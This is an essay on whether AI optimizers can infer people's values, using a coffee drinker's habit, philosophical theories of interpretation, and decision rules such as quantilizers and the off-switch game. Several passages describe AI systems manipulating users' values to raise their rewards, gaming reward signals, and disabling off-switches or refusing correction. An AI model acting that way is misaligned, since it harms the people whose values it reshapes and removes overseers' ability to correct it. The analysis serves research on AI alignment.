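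The smaller judge reached 82% only after its verdicts on some biases were reversed. It consistently chose the wrong answer for those biases, which the researchers identified using 20 labeled examples of each bias. This is a small version of the problem with reversed values, because the judge could distinguish the two answers but labels were needed to establish which one was the mistake.

In these datasets, somebody had already decided which answers were unbiased. Probability theory gives the right answer to the Linda problem, but no comparable theory shows whether drinking coffee every morning is a mistake. Even when the method finds a mistake, a β near 0 only makes the reward model ignore that choice. If the judge attributed every cup of coffee to craving, the reward model would learn almost nothing from the cups and would need other evidence that the woman would rather go without. Horter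 and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer risks paternalism. They respond that they allow it only where long-running experiments have shown that people choose less rationally.

Models can also fail at an earlier stage, by missing what a person did. In *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), Gemini-3.1-Pro watched demonstrations of household tasks and had to name the preferences behind them. It was correct about 63% of the time for preferences between options and 52% for preferences about sequences of steps. After demonstrations in which someone washed fruit before cutting it, the model often left out the brief washing step.

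Combining a language model with an explicit calculation can help. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) gives the example of Carol, who is planning a surprise party for Alice and has to work out what food Alice likes from what she does. A language model generated twenty hypotheses about Alice's tastes, and the method then updated their probabilities using her actions. It gave a probability of 37% to the two correct hypotheses, compared with 5% when the language model answered directly. The language model supplies hypotheses that a person would find sensible, which excludes reversed values from the start. The calculation can then distinguish between these hypotheses, provided they predict different actions.

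### When the optimizer changes the person

Several of these remedies rely on the person's later approval. She compares outcomes the optimizer proposes, answers its questions, or tells it afterward whether it got her values right. These remedies work less well if the optimizer has changed what she approves of.

Armstrong and Mindermann begin with the example of a system that shows people a manipulative ad and infers from their purchases that they like the product. Another interpretation is that their values haven't changed and the ad has made them act against those values. Both interpretations fit their behavior before and after the ad. On the second, the system has overridden their values. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding as putting people in a situation where their own behavior leads to high regret.

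An optimizer that is almost certain of the right interpretation may still have a reason to create a new desire in someone. Suppose an AI could get a woman hooked on a phone game that it can let her win all day. It thinks there is only a 1% chance that she would then truly value winning. If she did, the result would be worth 100. If she didn't, her life with the game would be worth 9.5 by her original values, compared with 10 without it. The expected value of getting her hooked is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5, or about 10.4, which is more than 10, so the AI gets her hooked. Because it can choose which new desire to create, it can look for one that is very easy to satisfy.

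*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when a person's values change. In its main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. The first time, Bob hates it and scores it at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he scores each showing at 100. An AI that maximizes the sum of the scores he gives at the time of each showing will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Asking Bob again later would not reveal a problem, because he would say he wanted more.

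Experiments suggest that milder forms of this already happen. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people who talked with one of three commercial language models shifted their reported priorities toward personal interests by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the rating scale, relative to a control group. The shift had almost disappeared by the next task. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found lasting changes in the direction the chatbot was steering. But in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), where 336 people talked with a chatbot about American defense spending, those whose values clashed with the chatbot's tended to move the other way.

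A user's opinion of the system is a poor guide to whether this has happened. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, people's opinions of the models did not predict whose priorities would shift. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) gave some participants AI advice tailored to their situation. These participants moved their rankings closer to the AI's and reported feeling more influenced, but the study detected no other change in how they rated the AI, so a developer who collected only satisfaction scores would have missed the shift.

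Recording a person's values before the optimizer acts, and continuing to use those, does not always protect the person. It would protect Bob if the AI met him before he became a conspiracy theorist. If the AI met him afterward, it would keep him one, and would convert him again if he began to lose interest. Carroll and colleagues give another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI that serves this ambition will encourage him to become one, although he will dislike the life once he has it, and will keep encouraging him after he wants to stop.

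Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's values should count when those values change over time. They find that each one either gives an AI reasons to influence people in ways they may not want or makes it so cautious that it often does nothing. One of the eight is to pick the values that seem correct and use them throughout, but that requires a normative assumption about which values are correct.

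They also point out that Bob's scores could describe other cases. Suppose an AI persuades a man to take up running, which he hates at first and then loves. His reactions could go from −100 to 100 too, and most people would be glad that the AI had persisted. An observer who had only the scores could not tell which of the two men the AI had helped.

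## If no fact decides between the interpretations, can an optimizer be wrong?

A developer could use this uncertainty as a defense. Suppose a helper clears out the coffee, and the woman's sister complains that it ignored what she wants. The developer replies that the helper acted on the reluctant-drinker interpretation, which is correct by every standard there is. The willing-drinker interpretation is equally correct, but no further fact favors it. The developer argues that serving a person's values can only mean doing what is best according to a correct account of them, so either removing or stocking the coffee would have served her. On this view, the helper can't be mistaken as long as it follows one of the correct interpretations.

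When an instruction is vague, we often accept more than one way of handling a borderline case. If a bride wants her tall cousins at the back of a photograph, the photographer can put a cousin of medium height in either row without getting it wrong. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026) gives a reason why unclear cases may matter less than clear ones. There may be no answer to whether a self-copying pattern in a computer simulation is alive. But whatever makes the case unclear may also remove much of what we value in ordinary living things, so we can care less about the pattern.

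The coffee drinker's case is unclear in a different way, because thirty mornings of coffee score 30 under one interpretation and 0 under the other, even if no fact decides between them. Carlsmith also thinks some unclear cases matter. He writes that there may be no objectively correct way to extend our moral practices to medical experiments on pigs, yet people still care which way is chosen, partly because one way of reasoning is their own.

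### True on every interpretation

Philosophers use **supervaluation** to reason with vague words, and it also helps here. A claim counts as true if it is true on every admissible reading, false if it is false on every one, and unsettled otherwise. For claims about a person, the admissible readings are the interpretations that meet all the standards of correctness equally well.

| Claim | Willing drinker | Reluctant drinker | Result |
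|---|---|---|---|
| She drinks coffee every morning | True | True | True |
| Stocking the coffee serves her values | True | False | Unsettled |
| Clearing it out serves her values | False | True | Unsettled |
| At least one of the two serves her values | True | True | True |
| Both serve her values | False | False | False |

The developer's defense depends on confusing the last two rows. At least one of the choices, the stocking or the clearing, serves the woman, although no fact determines which. The defense requires both to serve her, and that is false on either interpretation.

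The sister's complaint has the same problem, because "the helper made a mistake" is true if the woman is a willing drinker and false if she is a reluctant one. So the developer is right that nobody can truthfully accuse the helper of a mistake, but the developer can't truthfully say that it served the woman either, which is a serious problem for a system whose purpose was to serve her.

An optimizer can still be wrong if it does badly under both interpretations, as a helper would if it woke her every morning at four to ask about coffee.

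If the developer claims only that the helper served her under the reluctant-drinker interpretation, success becomes too easy. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that every reward function fits every policy, so if fitting her behavior were enough to make an interpretation admissible, even waking her at four would serve her under some interpretation. Supervaluation, which requires an action to serve her under every admissible interpretation, would have the opposite problem, since no action would qualify. Either way, the verdict depends on which interpretations we admit, and we can't determine that from her behavior alone.

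The defense may also seem plausible because it treats the lack of a fact as a tie. If stocking the coffee and clearing it out were equally good for her, adding a packet of biscuits worth 0.5 to her to the second option would break the tie. But over thirty mornings, the scores for stocking and clearing are 30 and 0.5 if she is a willing drinker, and 0 and 30.5 if she is a reluctant one. The biscuits don't change which option is better under either interpretation.

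Philosophers call two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that AI agents never recognize such cases, though people often do. It adds that preference data can't reveal someone's values in these cases, because the person has no preference to record.

### Would Davidson accept that both interpretations are correct?

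Setting a room to 20° Celsius produces the same temperature as setting it to 68° Fahrenheit. Likewise, if two interpretations of a person differ only in notation, anyone who uses them properly should get the same result from both. But the interpretations of the coffee drinker lead to different kitchens. Davidson could say that the helper has misused them, or that they were never two notations for the same state of mind.

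The objection is that the helper misused an interpretation by taking the woman's values from it and discarding its planner. A helper that kept the whole interpretation would put coffee in the cupboard whether it interpreted her as willing or reluctant. This removes the disagreement but also most of the help, because the helper can now only do what she would have done herself.

Ordinary kindness requires separating a person's desires from her mistakes. If a woman is about to put salt in her coffee, thinking it is sugar, a friend will pass her the sugar. The friend acts on the woman's desire for sweet coffee and ignores her belief about what is in the jar. People do this all the time, so Davidson can't dismiss it as something that only optimizers do.

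He would do better to deny that both interpretations are correct, since they rank her preferences in opposite orders. His comparison with temperature would then hold, but only for interpretations that we can convert into each other without changing what a helper should do. Anyone who relies on the comparison has to show that such a conversion exists, and showing that the interpretations fit behavior equally well is not enough.

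If two interpretations give different advice, that is good evidence that they differ in more than notation, but it doesn't prove that one of them is right. Dennett thinks that interpretations can differ in substance with no fact to decide between them. In *The nature of representation interview* (2015), a philosopher who studied Lewis's theory of interpretation says his early work led him to think that we can't simply live with such indeterminacy, because beliefs and desires with indeterminate content could not do the work we need from them. He also thought that the extra rules proposed to remove it, including Lewis's, had failed.

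### Who chooses, and for whose purposes?

When two patterns both predict a person well, Dennett lets the observer choose between them on "idiosyncratic pragmatic grounds". This is reasonable for Brown and Jones, who lose only their own money when they bet wrongly on Ella, but less reasonable when the observer can act on the person. A coffee company would find it convenient to treat the woman as a willing drinker, and a health insurer might prefer to treat her as a reluctant one. Both could predict her shopping perfectly, and Dennett's criterion does not give her purposes priority over theirs.

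Dennett did not intend the criterion for that purpose. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) explains to AI researchers Dennett's method of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Alex Flint praised the explanation in a review but noted that the method includes no guidance on what to do about dangerous AI. Rohin Shah commented that a method that predicts a system well in familiar circumstances may predict it poorly in new ones. Both points also apply to people, because an optimizer acts on people and puts them in new circumstances.

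One of Dennett's examples suggests a better way to choose between interpretations. To show that people sometimes want to remove the noise from a pattern rather than ignore it, he printed a sentence full of misspellings and imagined its effect on a copy editor. The editor would normally correct the misspellings, but Dennett, as the author, decided to keep them. Someone who uses a pattern only to predict leaves the noise alone, but an optimizer that classifies the morning coffee as noise would remove it, as an editor removes errors. The example suggests that the person whose coffee it is should decide whether it stays.

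The coffee drinker could have a similar authority over the interpretation of her own life. We usually trust what people say about their desires because they know their own minds better than we do. If no fact settles what she wants, that reason disappears, because there is nothing for her to know. But she can still have authority because it is her life. The absence of a fact may even strengthen this second reason, since no expert can claim to have discovered that she is wrong.

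On this view, her request to clear out the coffee can authorize its removal even if it doesn't reveal a hidden desire, just as a signed consent form authorizes an operation without proving what the patient most deeply wants. A defender of the willing-drinker interpretation might object that she asked only because it sounded healthy. Her motive would matter if we were using the request as evidence of what she wants, but she still gave permission, as does a patient who agrees to an operation to seem brave.

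But a signature obtained by deception doesn't count, and an optimizer may be able to influence what she asks for. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that developers who judge a system only by whether it satisfies expressed preferences cannot tell whether it respects people's agency or gets their agreement by shaping what they want. Carlsmith considers manipulation one of the concepts that highly capable AI most needs to apply in ways we would endorse, including in cases too complicated for us to follow. The person's authority therefore depends on the distinction between informing and manipulating her, and the exact boundary may also be indeterminate.

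Another approach is to let the helper's role determine whose purposes count. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes that AI systems should follow standards appropriate to their social roles, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. A barista can properly sell the woman a coffee, and a counselor can properly help her give it up, without either knowing what she ultimately values. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* objects that role standards can themselves produce incommensurable options. A general-purpose assistant also has a much less definite role than a barista.

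### What the philosophers' verdicts support

A follower of Davidson or Dennett could reply that their theories were never about how to act on someone's values, so bad results from acting on them can't refute the theories. If someone overheats a house, the fault needn't lie with the thermometer. This reply is largely right, but it requires us to separate three claims:

- People really have beliefs and desires.
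- Finding an interpretation that fits a person is enough to understand them.
- An optimizer can safely maximize the values in any interpretation that fits.

Davidson argued that beliefs and desires are real and that interpretation is an adequate way to understand people. Dennett defends a milder version of both claims. He considers beliefs real because talking about them reveals patterns that make people predictable. Neither argues that the attributed values are safe to maximize, and their claims don't imply it. Maximizing those values is safe only if every interpretation that fits recommends a policy that is acceptable under all the others. The two interpretations of the coffee drinker don't meet this condition, even if her desires are real and both interpreters can talk with her easily.

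The reply leaves some doubt about what it takes to understand someone. If understanding the coffee drinker means being able to predict her and follow what she says, either interpretation may be enough. But we also expect a friend who understands us to know when to encourage a habit and when to help us break it. An interpreter who can't tell a willing drinker from a reluctant one does not understand her in this sense.

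Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, reaches a similar position about the values of AI systems. His example is a frog that snaps at a small metal ball and may have been aiming at a fly, at food or at any dark moving spot. Petersen sympathizes with Dennett's view that no fact settles which it was, and that this is not a serious problem. Yet he says that getting the exact content right is "very much at issue" when we want an AI to share our values. A machine rewarded for camera images of paperclips might value paperclips, or it might value only pictures of them, in which case it could satisfy itself by taping a picture to the camera.

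He suggests rewarding the machine through several separate channels, such as the feel of the wire and the sound of clips landing on a pile, so that fewer interpretations of its goal would fit. Designers can do this because they decide what to reward, but nobody can redesign the coffee drinker to make her desires easier to interpret.

### Can AI serve people who have no single set of true values?

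Some AI researchers accept that human values are indeterminate and still want to build systems that learn them. In his five-post series *Reducing Goodhart*, Charlie Steiner argues against looking for a person's "True Values". He says in the last post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, that several accounts of what a person wants may all be acceptable models of the same physical system, so we shouldn't treat them as rival guesses about a single truth.

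This changes how he understands Goodhart's law. On the usual account, an optimizer fails when it pursues a measure that comes apart from what people truly value. Steiner instead compares inferred values only with other inferred values. An optimizer can then go wrong without departing from any true values, in at least three ways:

- It models people in a way they would object to.
- It resolves conflicts between models of them in a way they don't like.
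- It pushes the world into a state where describing people as having preferences no longer makes sense.

These points help answer the developer's defense. A helper that cleared out the coffee might be following an admissible interpretation and still be wrong, because the woman objects to being treated as someone who can't control herself. Steiner wants AI to learn such opinions, which he calls meta-preferences, from what people say and do. He admits that this is self-referential, since the system needs some way of interpreting people before it can learn how they want to be interpreted. He accepts this and thinks we need no deep justification for wanting an AI to reason about us in a particular way.

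That seems right as an account of what we should ask for, but it doesn't resolve the worst cases. If an AI started with the reversed interpretation of a person, it would interpret her objections in reverse too. Steiner's method needs a sensible starting point, and he lists how simple that starting point can be among his open problems.

He also rejects the hope that a very strange world might be wonderful in ways we can't yet describe. He thinks the idea of a preference no longer makes sense where models of our preferences disagree completely, so he wants AI to be cautious about taking us there. In a discussion of the post, he said he wouldn't trust his own judgments in very strange situations, least of all in ones picked because his judgments there would be strange. He would want an AI he trusted to look at such a situation and then stay away from it. A reader agreed about situations picked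 in that way, but replied that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, especially if AI is supposed to invent new technologies. Caution therefore can't mean avoiding everything new, and it is hard to say which new situations to avoid.

Steiner reviews existing proposals on this basis. One is to make honest work easier for an AI than deception. If trainers reward dolphins for each piece of trash they bring, the dolphins may learn to tear the trash into smaller pieces. The trainers can prevent this by inspecting the whole pool before they give any reward. This approach works only while people understand what the system is doing. Another proposal is to have AI imitate human reasoning. Steiner prefers this but worries that the results may no longer reflect human values once the reasoning becomes much faster and longer than any person's.

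One critic of this outlook thinks a concept can pick out something real even if its boundaries are unclear. People may disagree about whether a sprouted acorn is a tree, but they can still learn a lot about trees from a few examples. Human values might be similar. This is a fair reply when interpretations agree about most of a person's life and differ only in borderline cases. It doesn't help with the coffee drinker, because the interpretations of her disagree about something she does every day.

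Another reader observed that the optimizer's job is no easier if people have no true values. The most favorable case is the one some researchers assume, in which a person has one precise set of values. If optimizing a near-perfect copy of those values can still go badly, so can optimizing when there are no true values to copy.

Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025), a philosopher, is more hopeful about finding definite values. He argues that human values have a rational structure, so an AI can infer some of them from others as well as from behavior. For example, if the woman values sound sleep and knows that coffee keeps her awake, she has a reason to drink less of it. This could make one sensible interpretation more likely than another. But it would not rule out an interpretation that reverses all her values, because someone who wanted to sleep badly would have an equally good reason to drink more.

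### Interpreting the optimizer

Other recent philosophical work considers the reverse problem of how people can identify an AI's goals. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that safety depends on distinguishing an AI's goals from its beliefs, because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one that aims to start a war. He proposes "thought logging", in which a second system would translate an AI's internal workings into a running list of its goals and judgments.

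Researchers have better evidence for this task than Davidson's interpreter, who could observe only behavior. They can inspect nearly everything inside a neural network, change it and see the effects. Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers trained a network to play the board game Othello. When they altered the internal activity representing a black piece so that it represented a white one, the network made moves that suited a white piece. Goals are harder to find this way. Chalmers notes that a widely used method for locating a language model's factual knowledge doesn't yet apply to its goals.

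*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) applies Quine's and Davidson's idea of indeterminacy to the interpretation of AI agents. If several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires fit an AI equally well, the thought log will depend partly on choices its designers made beforehand. The paper concludes that we must either find stricter constraints on interpretation or stop treating the best interpretation as what determines an AI's beliefs and desires.

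Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, point out that looking inside the system also requires assumptions, such as that researchers can list its possible goals. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) raises the more basic difficulty that we can describe anything that produces outputs as if it were pursuing a goal.

These doubts also weaken the developer's defense, which assumes that the helper is maximizing the woman's values under one correct interpretation of her. If the helper's goals are also open to interpretation, it may be unsettled whether it is pursuing her values or only her approval.

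### Do current AI systems maximize inferred values?

Developers train language models to maximize scores inferred from human judgments, but the scores rarely represent one person's values. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) gives the example of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. Raters considered how helpful, honest and harmless its answers were, and the developers reduced their feedback to a single reward signal.

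The usual justification for a single score is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which requires preferences to meet several conditions. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, human feedback meets almost none of them. People's preferences change while they are rating answers, depend on how a question is framed, and involve several qualities at once. The score is therefore an incomplete interpretation of any person. Developers also limit how far training can move a model from its original behavior, and a finished model usually answers a request without searching for whatever would best satisfy the user's values.

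Researchers have studied designs that come closer to full maximization, such as assistance games, in which a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing them at first. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists the standard principles, under which the robot's only objective is to satisfy those preferences as fully as possible and human behavior is its ultimate source of information about them. Indeterminacy is most troubling for such a robot because its objective depends on a distinction that its evidence may never settle.

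Carlsmith thinks developers should aim for AI that follows instructions rather than AI we would trust to maximize our values without limit. The AI's concepts would then only need to hold up under as much optimization as it applies to them. An AI that behaves honestly without trying to be as honest as possible is less likely to seek out strange cases where our idea of honesty gives no clear answer. A helper that the woman has asked to stop buying coffee needs to know what her request covers, including whether it applies to guests, but it doesn't need a complete account of her values.

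## How can an optimizer act when the interpretations disagree?

A helper that can't tell whether the coffee drinker is willing or reluctant could stock her cupboard, clear it out, buy decaf, or do nothing. Suppose a month of each action has the scores below, measured against doing nothing. The last column gives the larger of each action's regrets under the two interpretations.

| Action | Willing drinker | Reluctant drinker | Average | Lowest score | Largest regret |
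|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock coffee | 10 | −10 | 0 | −10 | 20 |
| Clear coffee out | −10 | 10 | 0 | −10 | 20 |
| Buy decaf | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

An optimizer that trusted either interpretation completely would never buy decaf, but decaf has the best figure in each of the last three columns.

### Averaging the scores

Decaf has the highest average when the interpretations get equal weight, and it remains highest as long as the probability that she is willing is between about 22% and 73%. The helper can therefore choose with only a rough estimate of that probability.

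The helper faces a harder problem if the rival to the willing-drinker interpretation reverses all her values, not just her attitude to coffee. Decaf then scores 4 under one interpretation and −4 under the other, which averages to zero when the two get equal weight. Every other action also averages zero, because 0.5R + 0.5(−R) = 0, so the helper would have no reason to prefer buying decaf to smashing every cup in the house.

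Unequal weights don't produce a compromise either. If R has probability p, the average is

pR + (1 − p)(−R) = (2p − 1)R.

If the helper gives R a 51% probability, stocking coffee scores 0.2, decaf 0.08 and clearing out −0.2, the same order as if it were certain of R. At 49%, the order reverses. Armstrong pointed out that no evidence can shift the odds between interpretations with identical predictions, so the helper's choice depends on the odds it started with.

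The average also depends on the units of each interpretation's scores. Multiplying all the reluctant drinker's scores by five changes no prediction if the planner is adjusted to match. But the averages become −20 for stocking coffee, 20 for clearing it out and 17 for decaf, so the helper clears the cupboard. If we multiply the willing drinker's scores by five instead, the helper stocks coffee.

Philosophers have the same difficulty when they average over moral theories. In an example from *Making decisions when both morally and empirically uncertain*, Devon gives a 25% probability to a theory on which a unit of human pleasure is worth ten units of fish pleasure, and 75% to a theory on which fish pleasure is worth nothing. Averaged over the two theories, a unit of human pleasure is worth 40 units of fish pleasure. This figure depends on the assumption that both theories value human pleasure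 equally. If the theory that ignores fish valued human pleasure ten times as much as the other, the figure would be 310.

### Preparing for the worst

A helper could instead choose the action whose lowest score across the interpretations is highest. This requires no probabilities. The helper would buy decaf, or do nothing if the shop had none. Neither choice can leave the woman worse off than before under either interpretation.

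This protection depends on which interpretations are on the list. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward function fits any behavior, so under one that fits hers, she secretly wants the helper to smash every cup in the house and loses 1,000 in any month when it doesn't. Suppose smashing the cups scores −50 under the two ordinary interpretations and 0 under this one. Every other action now has a lowest score of −1,000, so the helper smashes the cups. Averaging is less vulnerable to this problem. If the absurd interpretation has a probability of 0.1%, it lowers the average of every other action by only about 1, and decaf still wins. But if its scores were a thousand times larger, the helper would smash the cups under averaging too.

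Worst-case choice also depends on constants added to an interpretation's scores. Subtracting 100 from every score under the reluctant-drinker interpretation changes neither what she would do nor what is best for her if she is reluctant. But the lowest scores become −110 for stocking, −90 for clearing out, −94 for decaf and −100 for doing nothing, so the helper clears out the coffee. Minimizing the largest regret avoids this problem because regret compares actions only within one interpretation. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) also gives an example in which the two rules pick different actions. Regret still depends on the units of the scores. If the reluctant drinker's original scores are multiplied by ten, the largest regret is 40 for decaf and 20 for clearing out, so the helper again clears out the coffee.

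Machine-learning researchers use similar caution in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a fixed record of past behavior and can't try anything new. Some methods in effect give the lowest possible reward to every action missing from the record, as *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) explains. Milder methods subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each estimated score. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) shows that averaging and worst-case choice are the two ends of one formula:

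cautious score = −λ ln E[e^(−r/λ)].

Here E is the average over the possible scores r, and λ is again the training penalty, which shrinks as optimization gets stronger. With equal odds, stocking coffee gets −0.5 when λ is 100, −4.3 when it is 10 and −9.3 when it is 1, while decaf stays between 4 and 5. Stronger optimization therefore makes the rule more cautious. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula reduces to their average minus their variance divided by 2λ.

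Penalties of this kind work well in practice. *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) compared choosing actions by their estimated value with choosing them by that estimate minus 0.75 standard deviations. The data contained few examples of one action. The penalty reduced how often the system chose that action from 49% to 23% with the smallest dataset, and from 2% to 0.1% with the largest. The gain in value from the penalty fell from 0.053 with the smallest dataset to 0.004 with the largest, because more data left less uncertainty to guard against. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) proves that if a system picks the answer with the highest cautious estimate, its loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the amount of feedback, so four times as much feedback halves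 the loss.

The coffee drinker's case doesn't improve in this way, because the scores for stocking coffee will still be 10 and −10 after ten thousand cups. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* explains that a cautious rule loses at most the amount by which it underestimates the best option. If she is willing, stocking coffee is worth 10 and its cautious estimate is −10, so the helper is guaranteed to lose no more than 20, but no option in the table could lose more than that anyway.

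### Acting only where all the interpretations agree

Another cautious rule allows an action only if it beats doing nothing under every interpretation, much as Bernheim and Rangel rank two options only when a person's choices between them never conflict. Decaf passes, but stocking coffee and clearing it out both fail. The rule uses only whether each action ranks above or below doing nothing, so changing an interpretation's units or adding a constant to all its scores makes no difference.

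If R and −R are both on the list, no action can pass, because anything better than doing nothing under R is worse under −R. Milder disagreement can also rule out most actions if the list is long. If each of twenty interpretations allows 90% of possible actions, independently of the others, only about 12% of actions pass. The rule therefore works best with a short list of sensible interpretations, which someone has to choose using normative assumptions.

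"Doing nothing" also needs a definition. If the helper has delivered coffee every Monday for a year, doing nothing could mean making no delivery or leaving the standing order alone. Stopping the deliveries would benefit a reluctant drinker but harm a willing one, so requiring unanimity keeps in place whichever arrangement we call the default.

### Limiting the search

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting how hard a system optimizes. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the danger with a system told to make money on the stock market, which might cause a crash because its goal doesn't penalize one. Taylor's alternative, a **quantilizer**, starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as what people ordinarily do in the same situation, ranks the actions by score, and picks one at random from the top fraction q. A 1% quantilizer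 would pick from the highest-scoring 1% of ordinary trading plans.

Within that top fraction, the quantilizer multiplies each action's ordinary probability by 1/q, and it never chooses actions outside that fraction. So if ordinary behavior causes an average harm of c, the quantilizer causes an average of at most c/q, even if its score leaves out the harm. Suppose one ordinary plan in a million causes a crash with a harm of 10,000. Ordinary behavior then causes an average harm of 0.01 and a 1% quantilizer causes at most 1, while a maximizer might choose the crash every time and cause 10,000.

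Quantilizing lowers the average score. If scores follow a normal distribution, a 1% quantilizer averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 4.86 for the best of a million plans. *Explained simply quantilizers* says that adjusting the fraction trades capability against risk.

*When to use quantilization* argues for trusting ordinary behavior on the grounds that people who design a reward function may forget some possible failures, but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. If all we know about the omitted harms is that ordinary behavior keeps them low on average, quantilization gives the best possible guarantee.

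The guarantee is useful only if harmful actions are rare in the starting distribution. If that distribution makes every possible action equally likely, bizarre actions may be common in it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) covers quantilizers with this uniform starting distribution in its results on power-seeking. The guarantee also weakens if the quantilizer makes a new choice each day. If a harm requires a particular sequence of thirty daily actions, a 10% quantilizer that chooses daily can multiply its risk by 10³⁰. One that ranks whole monthly plans can multiply it by only 10.

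Quantilizers would handle the absurd interpretation well. If one ordinary helper in 100,000 smashes the cups, a 10% quantilizer will smash them at most once in 10,000 times, even if it believes she badly wants them smashed. Quantilizers protect her much less from unwanted coffee, because the trusted distribution guards against rare actions and stocking coffee is common. Suppose 30% of ordinary helpers stock coffee. A 10% quantilizer that uses the willing drinker's scores will stock it every time, since that is the highest-scoring action and is common enough to fill the top tenth. If she is reluctant, she loses 10.

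### Asking and deferring

In an **assistance game**, a person and a machine receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function, so the machine has a reason to learn it from what she does. Early studies used about ten or fewer possible reward functions, with goals such as collecting lemons in a small grid, while the environment in *AssistanceZero* (2025) has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible reward functions.

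To learn from an action, the machine needs to know how probable that action is under each reward function. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that these probabilities come from the person's whole policy. Suppose a willing drinker makes coffee on 97% of mornings and a reluctant one on 20%. A single cup then moves the machine from even odds to nearly five to one in favor of willing. If a reluctant drinker also makes coffee on 97% of mornings, the odds don't move. The machine also gets no warning that its model may be wrong. The paper notes that a robot typically loses confidence and doesn't act when it sees something very unlikely under all its hypotheses, but a morning coffee is likely under both hypotheses here.

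In the formal model from *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), a person's policy turns her private preference into an action, and the assistant's policy turns the action it sees into a response. If she would take the same action whatever her preference, the assistant must also respond the same way. A cooperative person would avoid this by telling the assistant what she wants. The assistant could then serve her well, provided it was right to assume that her words reveal her preference.

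Deferring can be worthwhile even before the machine has learned much. In the off-switch game, devised by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, a robot can act, do nothing, or propose an action and let a person stop it. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to stocking coffee being worth 10 or −10 to the woman. Acting at once has an expected value of 0. If she allows the action only when it is good for her, deferring has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

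This incentive weakens if she makes mistakes or the robot is overconfident. If she gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, deferring is worth 3. If the robot is also 90% sure that she wants coffee, acting is worth 8 and deferring 7, so it acts without asking. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot facing a fully rational person never disables its off-switch, while one facing a less rational person leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that a robot with another source of the same information may prefer to disable the switch, learn from that source and decide for itself. It also cites Ryan Carey's argument that a robot with wrong starting assumptions about a person's rationality or values may refuse correction even within this framework.

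The robot has no incentive to ask when the interpretations make identical predictions. If it proposes to stock coffee, the woman says yes whether she is willing or reluctant. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0, the same as acting without asking. Similarly, if she refused to let the robot smash her cups, that would not count against the absurd interpretation, which also predicts that she would refuse.

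Her refusal can still save the cups if the robot treats it as binding rather than as evidence. The robot may not do this by default. *The Veto Variable* treats human override as a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal is, which would give a robot a reason to avoid being overridden. But it also describes Paul Christiano's suggestion that training could produce stable deference by rewarding it and penalizing attempts to avoid shutdown. A robot trained this way can defer even when it doesn't expect to learn anything from doing so. It may bring coffee to a woman who would be better off without it, but it will stop if she tells it to next month.

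### Does indeterminacy call for different rules?

Averaging clearly makes sense when there is a fact the helper doesn't know. If no fact settles what the woman wants, it is less clear what the probabilities refer to. In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (2014), the philosopher J. Robert G. Williams argues that such cases may need their own rules. He imagines Alpha, a selfish man about to enter a machine that alters people so much that no fact determines whether Omega, the person who comes out, is still Alpha. Alpha can invest $100 so that Omega receives thousands, or spend it on a final party.

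| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 100 | −100 |
| Party | 10 | −90 |

If the machine instead gave Alpha an ordinary 50% chance of survival, investing would average 0 and the party −40, so he should invest. When survival is indeterminate, Williams doesn't average but considers each admissible way of settling whether Alpha survives, which he calls a **sharpening**. He permits any action that is best under at least one sharpening, so Alpha may invest or hold the party. Williams adds that Alpha should choose at random, giving each action a probability equal to the share of sharpenings that favor it.

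Alpha must then stick to his choice. If he invests and later sells the investment back for half the price, he has a worse party and Omega gets no riches. That outcome is worse than the original party whether or not he survives. A helper that bought coffee on Monday and threw it away on Tuesday would waste her money in the same way.

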